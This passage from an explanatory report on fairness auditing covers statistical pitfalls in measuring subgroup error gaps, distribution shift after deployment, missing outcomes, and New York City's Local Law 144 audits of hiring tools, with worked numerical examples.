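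Variation between models also doesn't always add to disparity. In *On Fairness and Stability*, Khan, Herasymuk and Stoyanovich (2023) compared instability with unequal error on COMPAS and on employment data from the American Community Survey. A decision tree on COMPAS and a neural network on the employment data were less stable but had smaller disparities. Variance can reduce error where a model's usual prediction is wrong. An auditor should therefore report the variation between retrained models separately from the disparity. If the variation is high, one model's disparity is a poor guide to the next one's, even if the average disparity is small.

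The errors of a model already in use matter to the people subject to it, even if its training sample was unusual. Retraining is more informative for an auditor who wants to judge a fitting method or predict how the next version will behave.

### Households and survey weights

The standard error formula treats every row as a separate draw from the population, which isn't how census surveys work. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (Ko, Ziani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the American Community Survey selects addresses, not individuals. People who live together therefore enter the data together, and the model may make similar mistakes about them. If every household supplied two rows and the correlation between their errors were 0.2, the standard error would be about 10% larger than the formula suggests. The formula can understate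 the error even more for a small group if a few large households supply many of its rows.

An even random split also separates the members of a two-person household half the time, which can make the measured gap too small. With household identifiers, which Adult lacks, an auditor can avoid this by keeping each household on one side of the split, and can resample whole households when calculating intervals.

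An auditor who wants the error rate for the US population has to apply the survey weights, but unequal weights make the estimate noisier. If 50 people have a weight of 1 and 50 have a weight of 3, the weighted rate from those 100 people is about as precise as an unweighted rate from 80.

In Rafe and Das's survey, weighting raised the average difference between the best-served and worst-served groups from 11.5 to 13.5 points. They conclude that unweighted audits understate disparities, because the weights give more influence to underrepresented groups. But they calculate each group's rate separately, so multiplying all of a group's weights by the same number would not change its rate. The increase must come from differences in weight within groups, and part of it is probably extra noise. If the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups were entirely noise, reducing the effective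 sample size by a little over a quarter would be enough to produce the increase.

Weights also can't make up for people the survey never reached. Ko and colleagues simulated a 1% sample of Nebraska in which each racial group received surveys in proportion to its size. The estimate of average income was well within its target error for the whole population, but the errors were systematically larger for Native, Black and Asian people than for White people. An audit that used such a sample would likewise measure a model's performance less accurately for those three groups.

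### Pooling small groups or leaving them out

If an audit leaves out a group that is too small to test, its summary contains no information about the people in that group, and Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise them. Leaving the group out is still the easiest option, and Narla's results show why it is tempting. A minimum of 30 rows per group also doesn't guarantee a useful estimate, since a rate near 50% measured on 30 people has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

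Merging small groups keeps their members in the audit but hides differences between them. If an auditor combined the four smaller race groups in Adult, the 32-neuron network's average gap for "non-White" people would be about 2.7 points. That is nearly twice the gap for Black people and well under half the gap for Asian-Pacific Islanders.

In partial pooling, the auditor moves each group's estimate towards the overall figure, and moves the estimates for the smallest groups furthest. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) tested a model of this kind on Adult and COMPAS. Even with very few rows, the model's estimates of disparity were steady and close to those that all the methods eventually reached with more data.

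Rafe and Das used partial pooling to set the thresholds that decide how many answers to include in each person's set. A group with n calibration rows, meaning rows reserved for setting the thresholds, kept a share n/(n + 50) of its own estimate and took the rest from the overall one. The smallest group, with 32 rows, kept 39%, and the largest, with 355, kept 88%. For Black college graduates, who had 45 calibration rows, the results were:

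| Threshold | Sets that included the true answer (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 86.7% |
| Group's own | 92.5% |
| Partially pooled | 89.5% |

The group's own threshold overshot the target and added an average of 0.44 of the five possible answers to each person's set. Across all 12 groups, separate thresholds widened the typical range from 13.5 to 14.7 points, while partial pooling left it almost unchanged at 13.3.

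Partial pooling pulls a small group's estimated gap toward the overall gap, even when the group really is different. If a group's true gap is 7 points, the overall gap is 1 point and the method weights them equally, the audit will report about 4 points on average. The estimate varies less from sample to sample, but it understates the problem for the people a subgroup audit is meant to protect.

Under several recent proposals, auditors would say when the data can't settle whether a gap is real. In *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical models, the auditor flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and reports how large a difference the data could have detected. Failing to find a disparity in such a group does not count as evidence that there is none. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) argues that the auditor should then choose among correcting the model,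 monitoring it, collecting more data and doing nothing, taking into account the group's size, the strength of the evidence and the setting where people will use the model.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) likewise recommends treating these groups as unresolved and publishing their sizes, intervals and raw disparities. If an auditor suspects harm in a group too small to test, the paper suggests using other evidence, such as the features the model uses, how group membership could affect the outcome through those features, and records of how the organisation makes decisions. For the 353 people in Adult's "Other" group, an auditor could check whether the model relies on country of birth and how many training rows come from each country, neither of which requires a larger test set.

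## Whether a gap found before deployment foretells error after it

A subgroup's gap measures only how much the model's error rises on new people from the same source as the training rows. Once deployed, the model may be used on people who live in another state or apply several years later. The group's error can then rise further, fall or stay the same, even if the auditor had enough rows to show that the gap was real.

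### From training error to error in use

Let Use(g) be the model's error rate on members of group g after deployment. Then

Use(g) − Train(g) = Gap(g) + [Use(g) − Test(g)].

A group's error after deployment equals its training error, plus the gap between its training and test error, plus any later change from its test error. The later change usually comes from distribution shift, a difference between the population a model was built on and the one it is used on. Subtracting one group's figures from another's shows that the disparity after deployment equals the training disparity, plus the difference in gaps, plus the difference in later changes.

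Here is an invented audit of two groups, with samples large enough to ignore chance:

| | Training error | Test error | Error in use | Gap | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12% | 13% | 14% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Group B | 12% | 17% | 22% | 5 points | 5 points |
| B minus A | 0 points | 4 points | 8 points | 4 points | 4 points |

The disparity grows from 0 points in training to 4 on the test data and 8 after deployment. Half of the final disparity comes from the gaps and half from the later changes, so an auditor who stopped at the test data would have found only half of it. The two parts need not be equal. Group B could have had the same 5-point gap and no later change, or no gap and a later change of 10 points.

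An auditor who sees only the 22% can't tell which of these happened, and the remedies differ. The table shows three ways for a group to reach the same error in use:

| Training | Test | In use | What the pattern supports | Remedy to test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 22% | 22% | Most of the error lies outside the gap | Better features, or separate terms for the group |
| 12% | 22% | 22% | The group has too few examples, or the model fits too closely | Stronger regularisation, then more rows from the same source |
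| 12% | 12% | 22% | The population or the outcome has changed | Refitting on recent rows from the population in use |

When error is high throughout, better features or separate terms may lower it. If neither does, much of the error may be irreducible.

When the gap is large, it makes sense to try refitting with a stronger penalty before collecting more data, because refitting takes little effort. If refitting raises the group's test error, collecting more data is more likely to help.

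When error rises only after deployment, the developer should first check that the outcome still means the same thing. For example, after ten years of inflation, a fixed $50,000 threshold divides the income distribution at a different point. Collecting more data like the original training set would improve the model's predictions for a population it no longer serves.

In the audit, group B's error rises from training to test and again after deployment. To separate the two increases, the auditor can score each candidate model on both the test rows and labelled rows collected after deployment. If a stronger regularization penalty cuts group B's test error from 17% to 14% and its error after deployment from 22% to 19%, the penalty has not reduced the 5-point increase between test and deployment.

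Some of what looks like population shift is overfitting to the test data. If a developer tries many models and keeps the one with the lowest test error, that figure will tend to understate the model's true error, and error in use will be higher even if the population stays the same. An auditor can check for this by testing the model on fresh rows from the original source. If group B's error were 17% on the test set, 19% on fresh rows and 22% in use, then 2 of the 5 points would come from reusing the test set and 3 from a change in the population.

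### How different changes affect a group's error

A model can meet a different population in several ways, and they don't all affect a group's error:

| What changes | What stays the same | Effect on a group's error |
|---|---|---|
| The groups' shares of the population | Everything within each group | None |
| The share of higher earners in a group | The features of its higher earners and of its lower earners | False negative and false positive rates hold, but overall error can change |
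| How features relate to income | Possibly nothing | Any error rate can change |

If group B grew from 5% to 20% of the population, with the test errors above, the overall error would rise from 13.2% to 13.8%, but neither group's error would change. One advantage of measuring error by group is that a shift like this in the population's makeup doesn't affect the results.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse a change in how common the outcome is within each group. They assume that higher earners in each group look the same before and after deployment, and that lower earners do too. Each group's false negative and false positive rates then stay exactly the same, because each rate concerns only higher earners or only lower earners. A model that satisfied equalised odds on its original population would therefore still satisfy it after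 deployment.

The share of people whom the model predicts to be higher earners does not carry over. If h is the group's share of higher earners, then

Selection rate = h × true positive rate + (1 − h) × false positive rate.

Take a group with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, and let its share of higher earners double from 20% to 40%. The model treats higher earners and lower earners exactly as before, but most summary figures change:

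| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 16% | 27% |
| Overall error | 12% | 19% |
| Positive predictions that are correct | 75% | 89% |

If another group's share of higher earners did not change, a model that had selected both groups at equal rates would now select them at rates 11 points apart. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model that is better than chance in both groups can't satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other. Their experiments use synthetic and semi-synthetic data, so we can't infer from them how often real changes take this form.

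Income data may often violate the assumption. When wages rise but the threshold stays fixed, the new higher earners are people who used to fall just below it. They probably look more like lower earners than the existing higher earners do, so the model would miss a larger share of them, raising the false negative rate.

A large gap between training and test error can predict higher error after deployment if people with feature values that were rare in the training data become more common. Suppose 5% of a group come from countries with only a handful of training rows, and the model misclassifies 40% of new people from those countries but 10% of the group's other members. The group's test error is 11.5%. If the share from those countries rises to 20% after deployment, the group's error rises to 16%, even though the error rate for each kind of person stays the same. An auditor who had traced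 the gap to country of birth could have predicted this. But if the relation between features and income changes, error can rise just as much in a group that had no gap.

### Models used in other states and later years

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding and colleagues trained separate gradient-boosted tree models on 2018 ACSIncome data from California, Texas, Indiana and New York, then tested each model on all 50 states. They measured accuracy and the difference between the shares of White and Black people whom the model predicted to be higher earners. Both measures varied substantially from state to state, and either could improve or worsen outside the training state. The researchers then adjusted each model's thresholds so that it classified equal shares of White and Black people as higher earners in its training state. In other states, the adjusted model's shares were often unequal.

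The same study shows that a remedy's effect in one state is a poor guide to its effect in another, even when developers fit and test a model in each state separately. Adjusting thresholds to equalise selection rates reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. A method that alters the features before fitting cut the disparity in selection rates by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others.

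Time made less difference. Ding and colleagues fitted a model to national data from 2014 and tested it on each year through 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the disparity in selection rates between White and Black people barely changed. The same was true of three models they had altered to reduce that disparity.

Unequal error can change over time even if the disparity in selection rates does not. Selection rates depend only on the model and people's features, and the features of a national workforce change slowly. Error also depends on outcomes, which can change without affecting selection rates. Suppose a model selects 30% of one group and 15% of another every year, while rising wages push a further 5% of the second group above $50,000. If the model still predicts "below" for all of those people, the second group's error rises by 5 points while the disparity in selection rates stays at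 15 points. Rising wages may also partly explain why accuracy slipped. Ding and colleagues describe similar results for other fairness criteria, which is somewhat reassuring, but their data cover only five years, and this comparison covers only two large racial groups.

These experiments also show that a small gap guarantees little about later accuracy. In the national model, the gap for a large group must have been close to zero, yet accuracy fell.

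A more recent test measured how a model from one state behaves in several others. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, trained logistic regressions on 80,000 Californians from ACSIncome and tested them in 11 other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents were White. They compared an ordinary model with five ways of reducing the disparity in positive predictions, four of which had a tolerance of 1 point in California. One of those four was Shifty, an earlier method meant to cope with changes in the population. Their "deployment gap" is not a difference in error. It measures how far a state's overall rate of positive predictions strays from a target, which they set at the ordinary model's average prediction in training. The table gives averages over the 11 states, except in the last column, which gives the worst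 state:

| Model | Accuracy | Disparity in positive predictions | Largest drift from the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Parity constraint in training | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Adjustment after training | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Their own method | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Variant of their own method (no fixed tolerance) | 75.8% | 4.8 points | 3.6 points |
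| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

All five remedies reduced the disparity in the new states, but only Shifty kept it within 1 point, and its accuracy was 10 points lower than the ordinary model's. The models were simple and trained on 80,000 rows, so overfitting can't explain much of the disparity that remained under the other methods. Most of it probably came from applying the models outside California. Every remedy except the new method also left the overall rate of positive predictions further from the target than the ordinary model did. The new method did best on that measure, but Taturyan and colleagues had tuned it for that purpose on three additional states.

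They ran the same comparison for true positive rates, which depend on errors. The average disparity in the new states was 8.1 points for the ordinary model, 3.6 with a constraint in training, 5.7 with an adjustment after training, 2.2 with both their own method and its variant, and 0.3 with Shifty. Asiaee and Aryan's theory implies that error-rate criteria transfer better than selection rates. Consistent with that, most of the remedies kept more of their benefit here than they did for selection rates, but the adjustment after training kept less.

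The results also suggest that these states differ mainly in ways other than racial mix. If racial mix were the only difference, the ordinary model's rate of positive predictions would differ by about 3.3 points between a state that is 68% White and one that is 95% White (0.27 × 12.2). The fitted trend across the 11 states implies a difference of only about 1.1 points, so other differences between the states must have offset much of the effect. This fits Shen and colleagues' earlier finding that adding Californian rows made models less accurate for South Dakotans.

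Neither of these studies compares each group's gap before deployment with the later change in its error, so neither shows whether an auditor could use the gap to predict that change. A researcher could test this with ACSIncome by fitting a model in each state, recording every group's gap, and checking whether error in later years or other states rises most for the groups with large gaps.

### Allowing for shift before it happens

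Before deployment, an auditor can ask how large the disparity could become if the population changed by a limited amount. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) develops such an audit. It calculates the largest disparity the model would have in any population within a chosen distance of the data, where distance measures how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other.

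People near the model's decision threshold matter most, because a small change in their features flips the prediction. In the simplest version, no one's features may move by more than a distance r, and a model passes if

(share of people within r of the threshold) ÷ (smaller group's share of the population) + measured disparity ≤ tolerance.

Suppose 1% of people are within r of the threshold and the measured disparity is 2 points. The left side is 4 points with two equal groups, 22 points if the smaller group is 5% of the population, and over 100 points if it is 0.8%, like the "Other" race group in Adult. In that last case, the audit can't rule anything out.

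Part of this penalty on small groups comes from a simplification in the formula, which allows for the possibility that everyone near the threshold belongs to the small group. If an auditor knows that 1% of each group is near the threshold, the fuller calculation by Ehyaei and colleagues adds at most 2 points in all three cases. But the auditor would have to estimate that 1% from the small group's own rows. In other versions of the audit, which limit the average movement over the whole population, small groups really are more exposed, because moving all of their few members adds little to that average.

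The calculation holds each group's size and its share of higher earners fixed, so it excludes the change that Asiaee and Aryan study. That change can raise overall error and shift selection rates without any change in what higher or lower earners look like. The auditor also has to choose r, and can't tell from data collected before deployment how far the population will move.

To test the method, Ehyaei and colleagues drew 1,000 rows from a dataset on applications for home equity credit, fitted a support vector machine (a type of classifier) and compared the worst-case disparity with the disparity in the full dataset. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the worst-case figure was usually higher, as intended. Because the samples came from that same full dataset, the experiment shows that the method guards against an unlucky sample, but not that the worst-case figure would cover the disparity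 in another state or year.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

To measure a model's error after deployment, an auditor needs to know what happened to the people it was used on, which can take time. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies a hospital that must choose among several models while already using them to predict whether patients will return within 30 days of discharge. The hospital can compare selection rates between groups as soon as the models make their predictions, but it has to wait for the outcomes to measure accuracy or equalised odds.

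Small groups make the wait longer. One term in the theoretical limit on the difficulty of finding the best model grows in proportion to 1/√(smallest group's share). This factor is 2 when the smallest group is a quarter of all patients and 10 when it is 1%. The result assumes that outcomes arrive without delay, so waiting for them would add to that difficulty.

Kher and colleagues model the delay as random and unrelated to the outcome, which is reasonable for readmission but not for loans. Suppose a lender approves 100 two-year loans, and borrowers default on 10 in the first year and repay the other 90 in full at the end of the second. After one year, the only loans with known outcomes are the 10 defaults, so an auditor who calculated an error rate from completed cases would conclude that every approval had been a mistake.

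Some outcomes never arrive. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. The auditor then sees wrongful approvals but not wrongful refusals. Take 1,000 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 900 | 600 |
| Accepted, then defaulted | 90 | 60 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 100 | 400 |
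| Lowest possible overall error | 9% | 6% |
| Highest possible overall error | 19% | 46% |

The default rate among accepted applicants is 10% in both groups, so the model's error on them is equal. But across all applicants, the error for group B could be anywhere from 13 points lower than for group A to 37 points higher, depending on how many rejected applicants would have repaid. The uncertainty is greatest for the group that the model rejects most often.

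The lender could resolve much of this uncertainty by accepting a few rejected applicants at random. If it lent to 40 of the 400 rejected applicants in group B and 20 repaid, the auditor would estimate that about 200 of the 400 would have repaid, and that the group's overall error was about 26%, with a standard error of roughly 3 points. The extra loans would lead to about 20 more defaults, which would cost the lender money and harm the people who default.

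If a lender builds its training and test data from past customers, both contain only people it accepted. The gap between training and test error before deployment can then be zero in every group even though the model is badly wrong about people the lender used to turn away.

When outcomes are missing, auditors sometimes use predictions instead. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) suggests that this can miss disparities. It studies systems that predict people's outcomes and then make decisions under a demographic parity constraint on the predictions. On Census income data, the constraint seemed to have removed the disparity by every measure available at the time of the decision, but about a third of the original disparity remained when measured against true outcomes. According to the paper's theory, collecting more data would not remove the problem,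 though the theory does not cover distribution shift.

Asiaee and Aryan's assumption offers another way to estimate error without outcomes. If a group's true and false positive rates carry over from the test data, its selection rate in use reveals its share of higher earners:

h = (selection rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate).

In the earlier example, a selection rate of 27% gives h = (27 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5) = 40%, which implies an overall error of 19%. This method works well when the test data contain many higher earners from the group. If they contain only about 20, as they might for a group as small as "Other" in Adult, the measured true positive rate of 60% could easily be 10 points too high. With a true rate of 50%, the same selection rate would imply that 49% of the group are higher earners and the overall error is 27%. The auditor also can't check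 the assumption without collecting some outcomes.

### What auditors can obtain

An outside auditor may have none of the data needed to calculate a gap:

| What the auditor has | What they can calculate for each group |
|---|---|
| Decisions and group membership | Selection rate |
| Decisions, group membership and true outcomes | Error in use |
| The model and labelled rows kept out of fitting | Test error |
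| The model and its training rows | Training error and, with test error, the gap |

An outsider can sometimes measure a model's error rate by collecting labelled cases and running them through it. But without knowing which people were in the training data, the outsider can't tell whether the result is training error, test error or a mixture. If the sample overlaps with the training data, the measured error will probably be too low.

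The developer has everything needed for the full comparison and could publish each group's training error, test error and row counts without releasing anyone's record. Outsiders would have to trust these figures, but could combine them with each group's error after deployment to find out which of the three patterns applies.

Regulators can have better access to data than researchers. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, entitles the national authorities that enforce it to see the training, validation and test data behind high-risk systems when they need it for their work. These systems include hiring tools. An authority with that access could calculate subgroup gaps itself.

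### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a much simpler audit of software that helps employers screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on different groups. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

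The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies how to calculate the impact ratio. The auditor works out the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of them, then divides it by the rate of the most selected category. In the rule's own example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so women have an impact ratio of 0.979. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median.

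None of this involves errors. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, 50 of them suitable in each case, and the tool selects 40 from each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people selected | 36 | 24 |
| Unsuitable people selected | 4 | 16 |
| Suitable people missed | 14 | 26 |
| Overall error | 18% | 42% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The tool passes the city's audit perfectly although it is wrong about group B more than twice as often. One argument for the rule is that an employer has selection rates for everyone who applied but will never know how most rejected applicants would have performed. A rule based on error rates would run into this missing-outcome problem in nearly every audit.

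The rule also improves on many academic audits by normally requiring data from actual use. These "historical data" are what employers collected while using the tool to assess candidates. An auditor may use "test data" only if there are too few historical data for a statistically significant audit. An employer about to use a tool for the first time may rely on test data or on other employers' historical data.

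The rule uses "test data" differently from machine learning. It defines the term as any data in a bias audit that are not historical, a definition that does not exclude the rows used to fit the tool. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department has set no requirements for test data and no standard of statistical significance, though the published summary must explain where the data came from. A tool could therefore pass its first audit on its own training rows, where a closely fitted model may select people at different rates than it will among new applicants.

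Historical data can also describe the wrong people. Employers may pool their data, and an employer that already uses the tool can rely on the pooled audit if it has contributed its own data. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection doesn't require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs. Given how much selection rates changed when Ding and colleagues moved a model between states, a pooled impact ratio may be a poor guide to the ratio at any one employer.

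An auditor may exclude from the impact ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the exclusion and still publish the category's size and selection rate. In Adult, an auditor could exclude the American Indian-Eskimo and "Other" groups, although "Other" had the second-largest gap in the networks that Kulynych and colleagues fitted. Asian-Pacific Islanders, who had the largest gap, make up 2.9% of the data and would stay in. But if two thirds of them are men, as in Adult as a whole, Asian-Pacific Islander men and women would each fall below 2% in the categories that combine race and sex.

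The exclusion has a sensible motive, since one selection can change a small group's impact ratio substantially. In the rule's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, an impact ratio of 0.789, which is just under the 0.8 that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb for disparate impact. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Publishing the raw numbers without the ratio seems a reasonable compromise, because readers can see how few people are involved.

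According to the city's guide, the law requires no specific action after an audit, even if the result is poor, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The guide also bars auditors from inferring people's race or sex when employers have not recorded it, so applicants who don't give this information are left out of the calculations. The auditor must report how many applicants were left out.

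Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study in which students searched the websites of 267 employers with open jobs in the city and found 14 audit reports. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An outsider can't see which employers do so.

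Enforcement has relied largely on complaints and education. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told a city council committee that the department had not received many complaints and was not an expert in AI or discrimination. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17.

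The criticism has not yet led to a new rule. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists other changes to the chapter that contains the hiring rule, but none to the hiring rule itself. Selection rates will therefore probably remain the city's legal test of a hiring tool until at least June 2027, when the period covered by the agenda ends.
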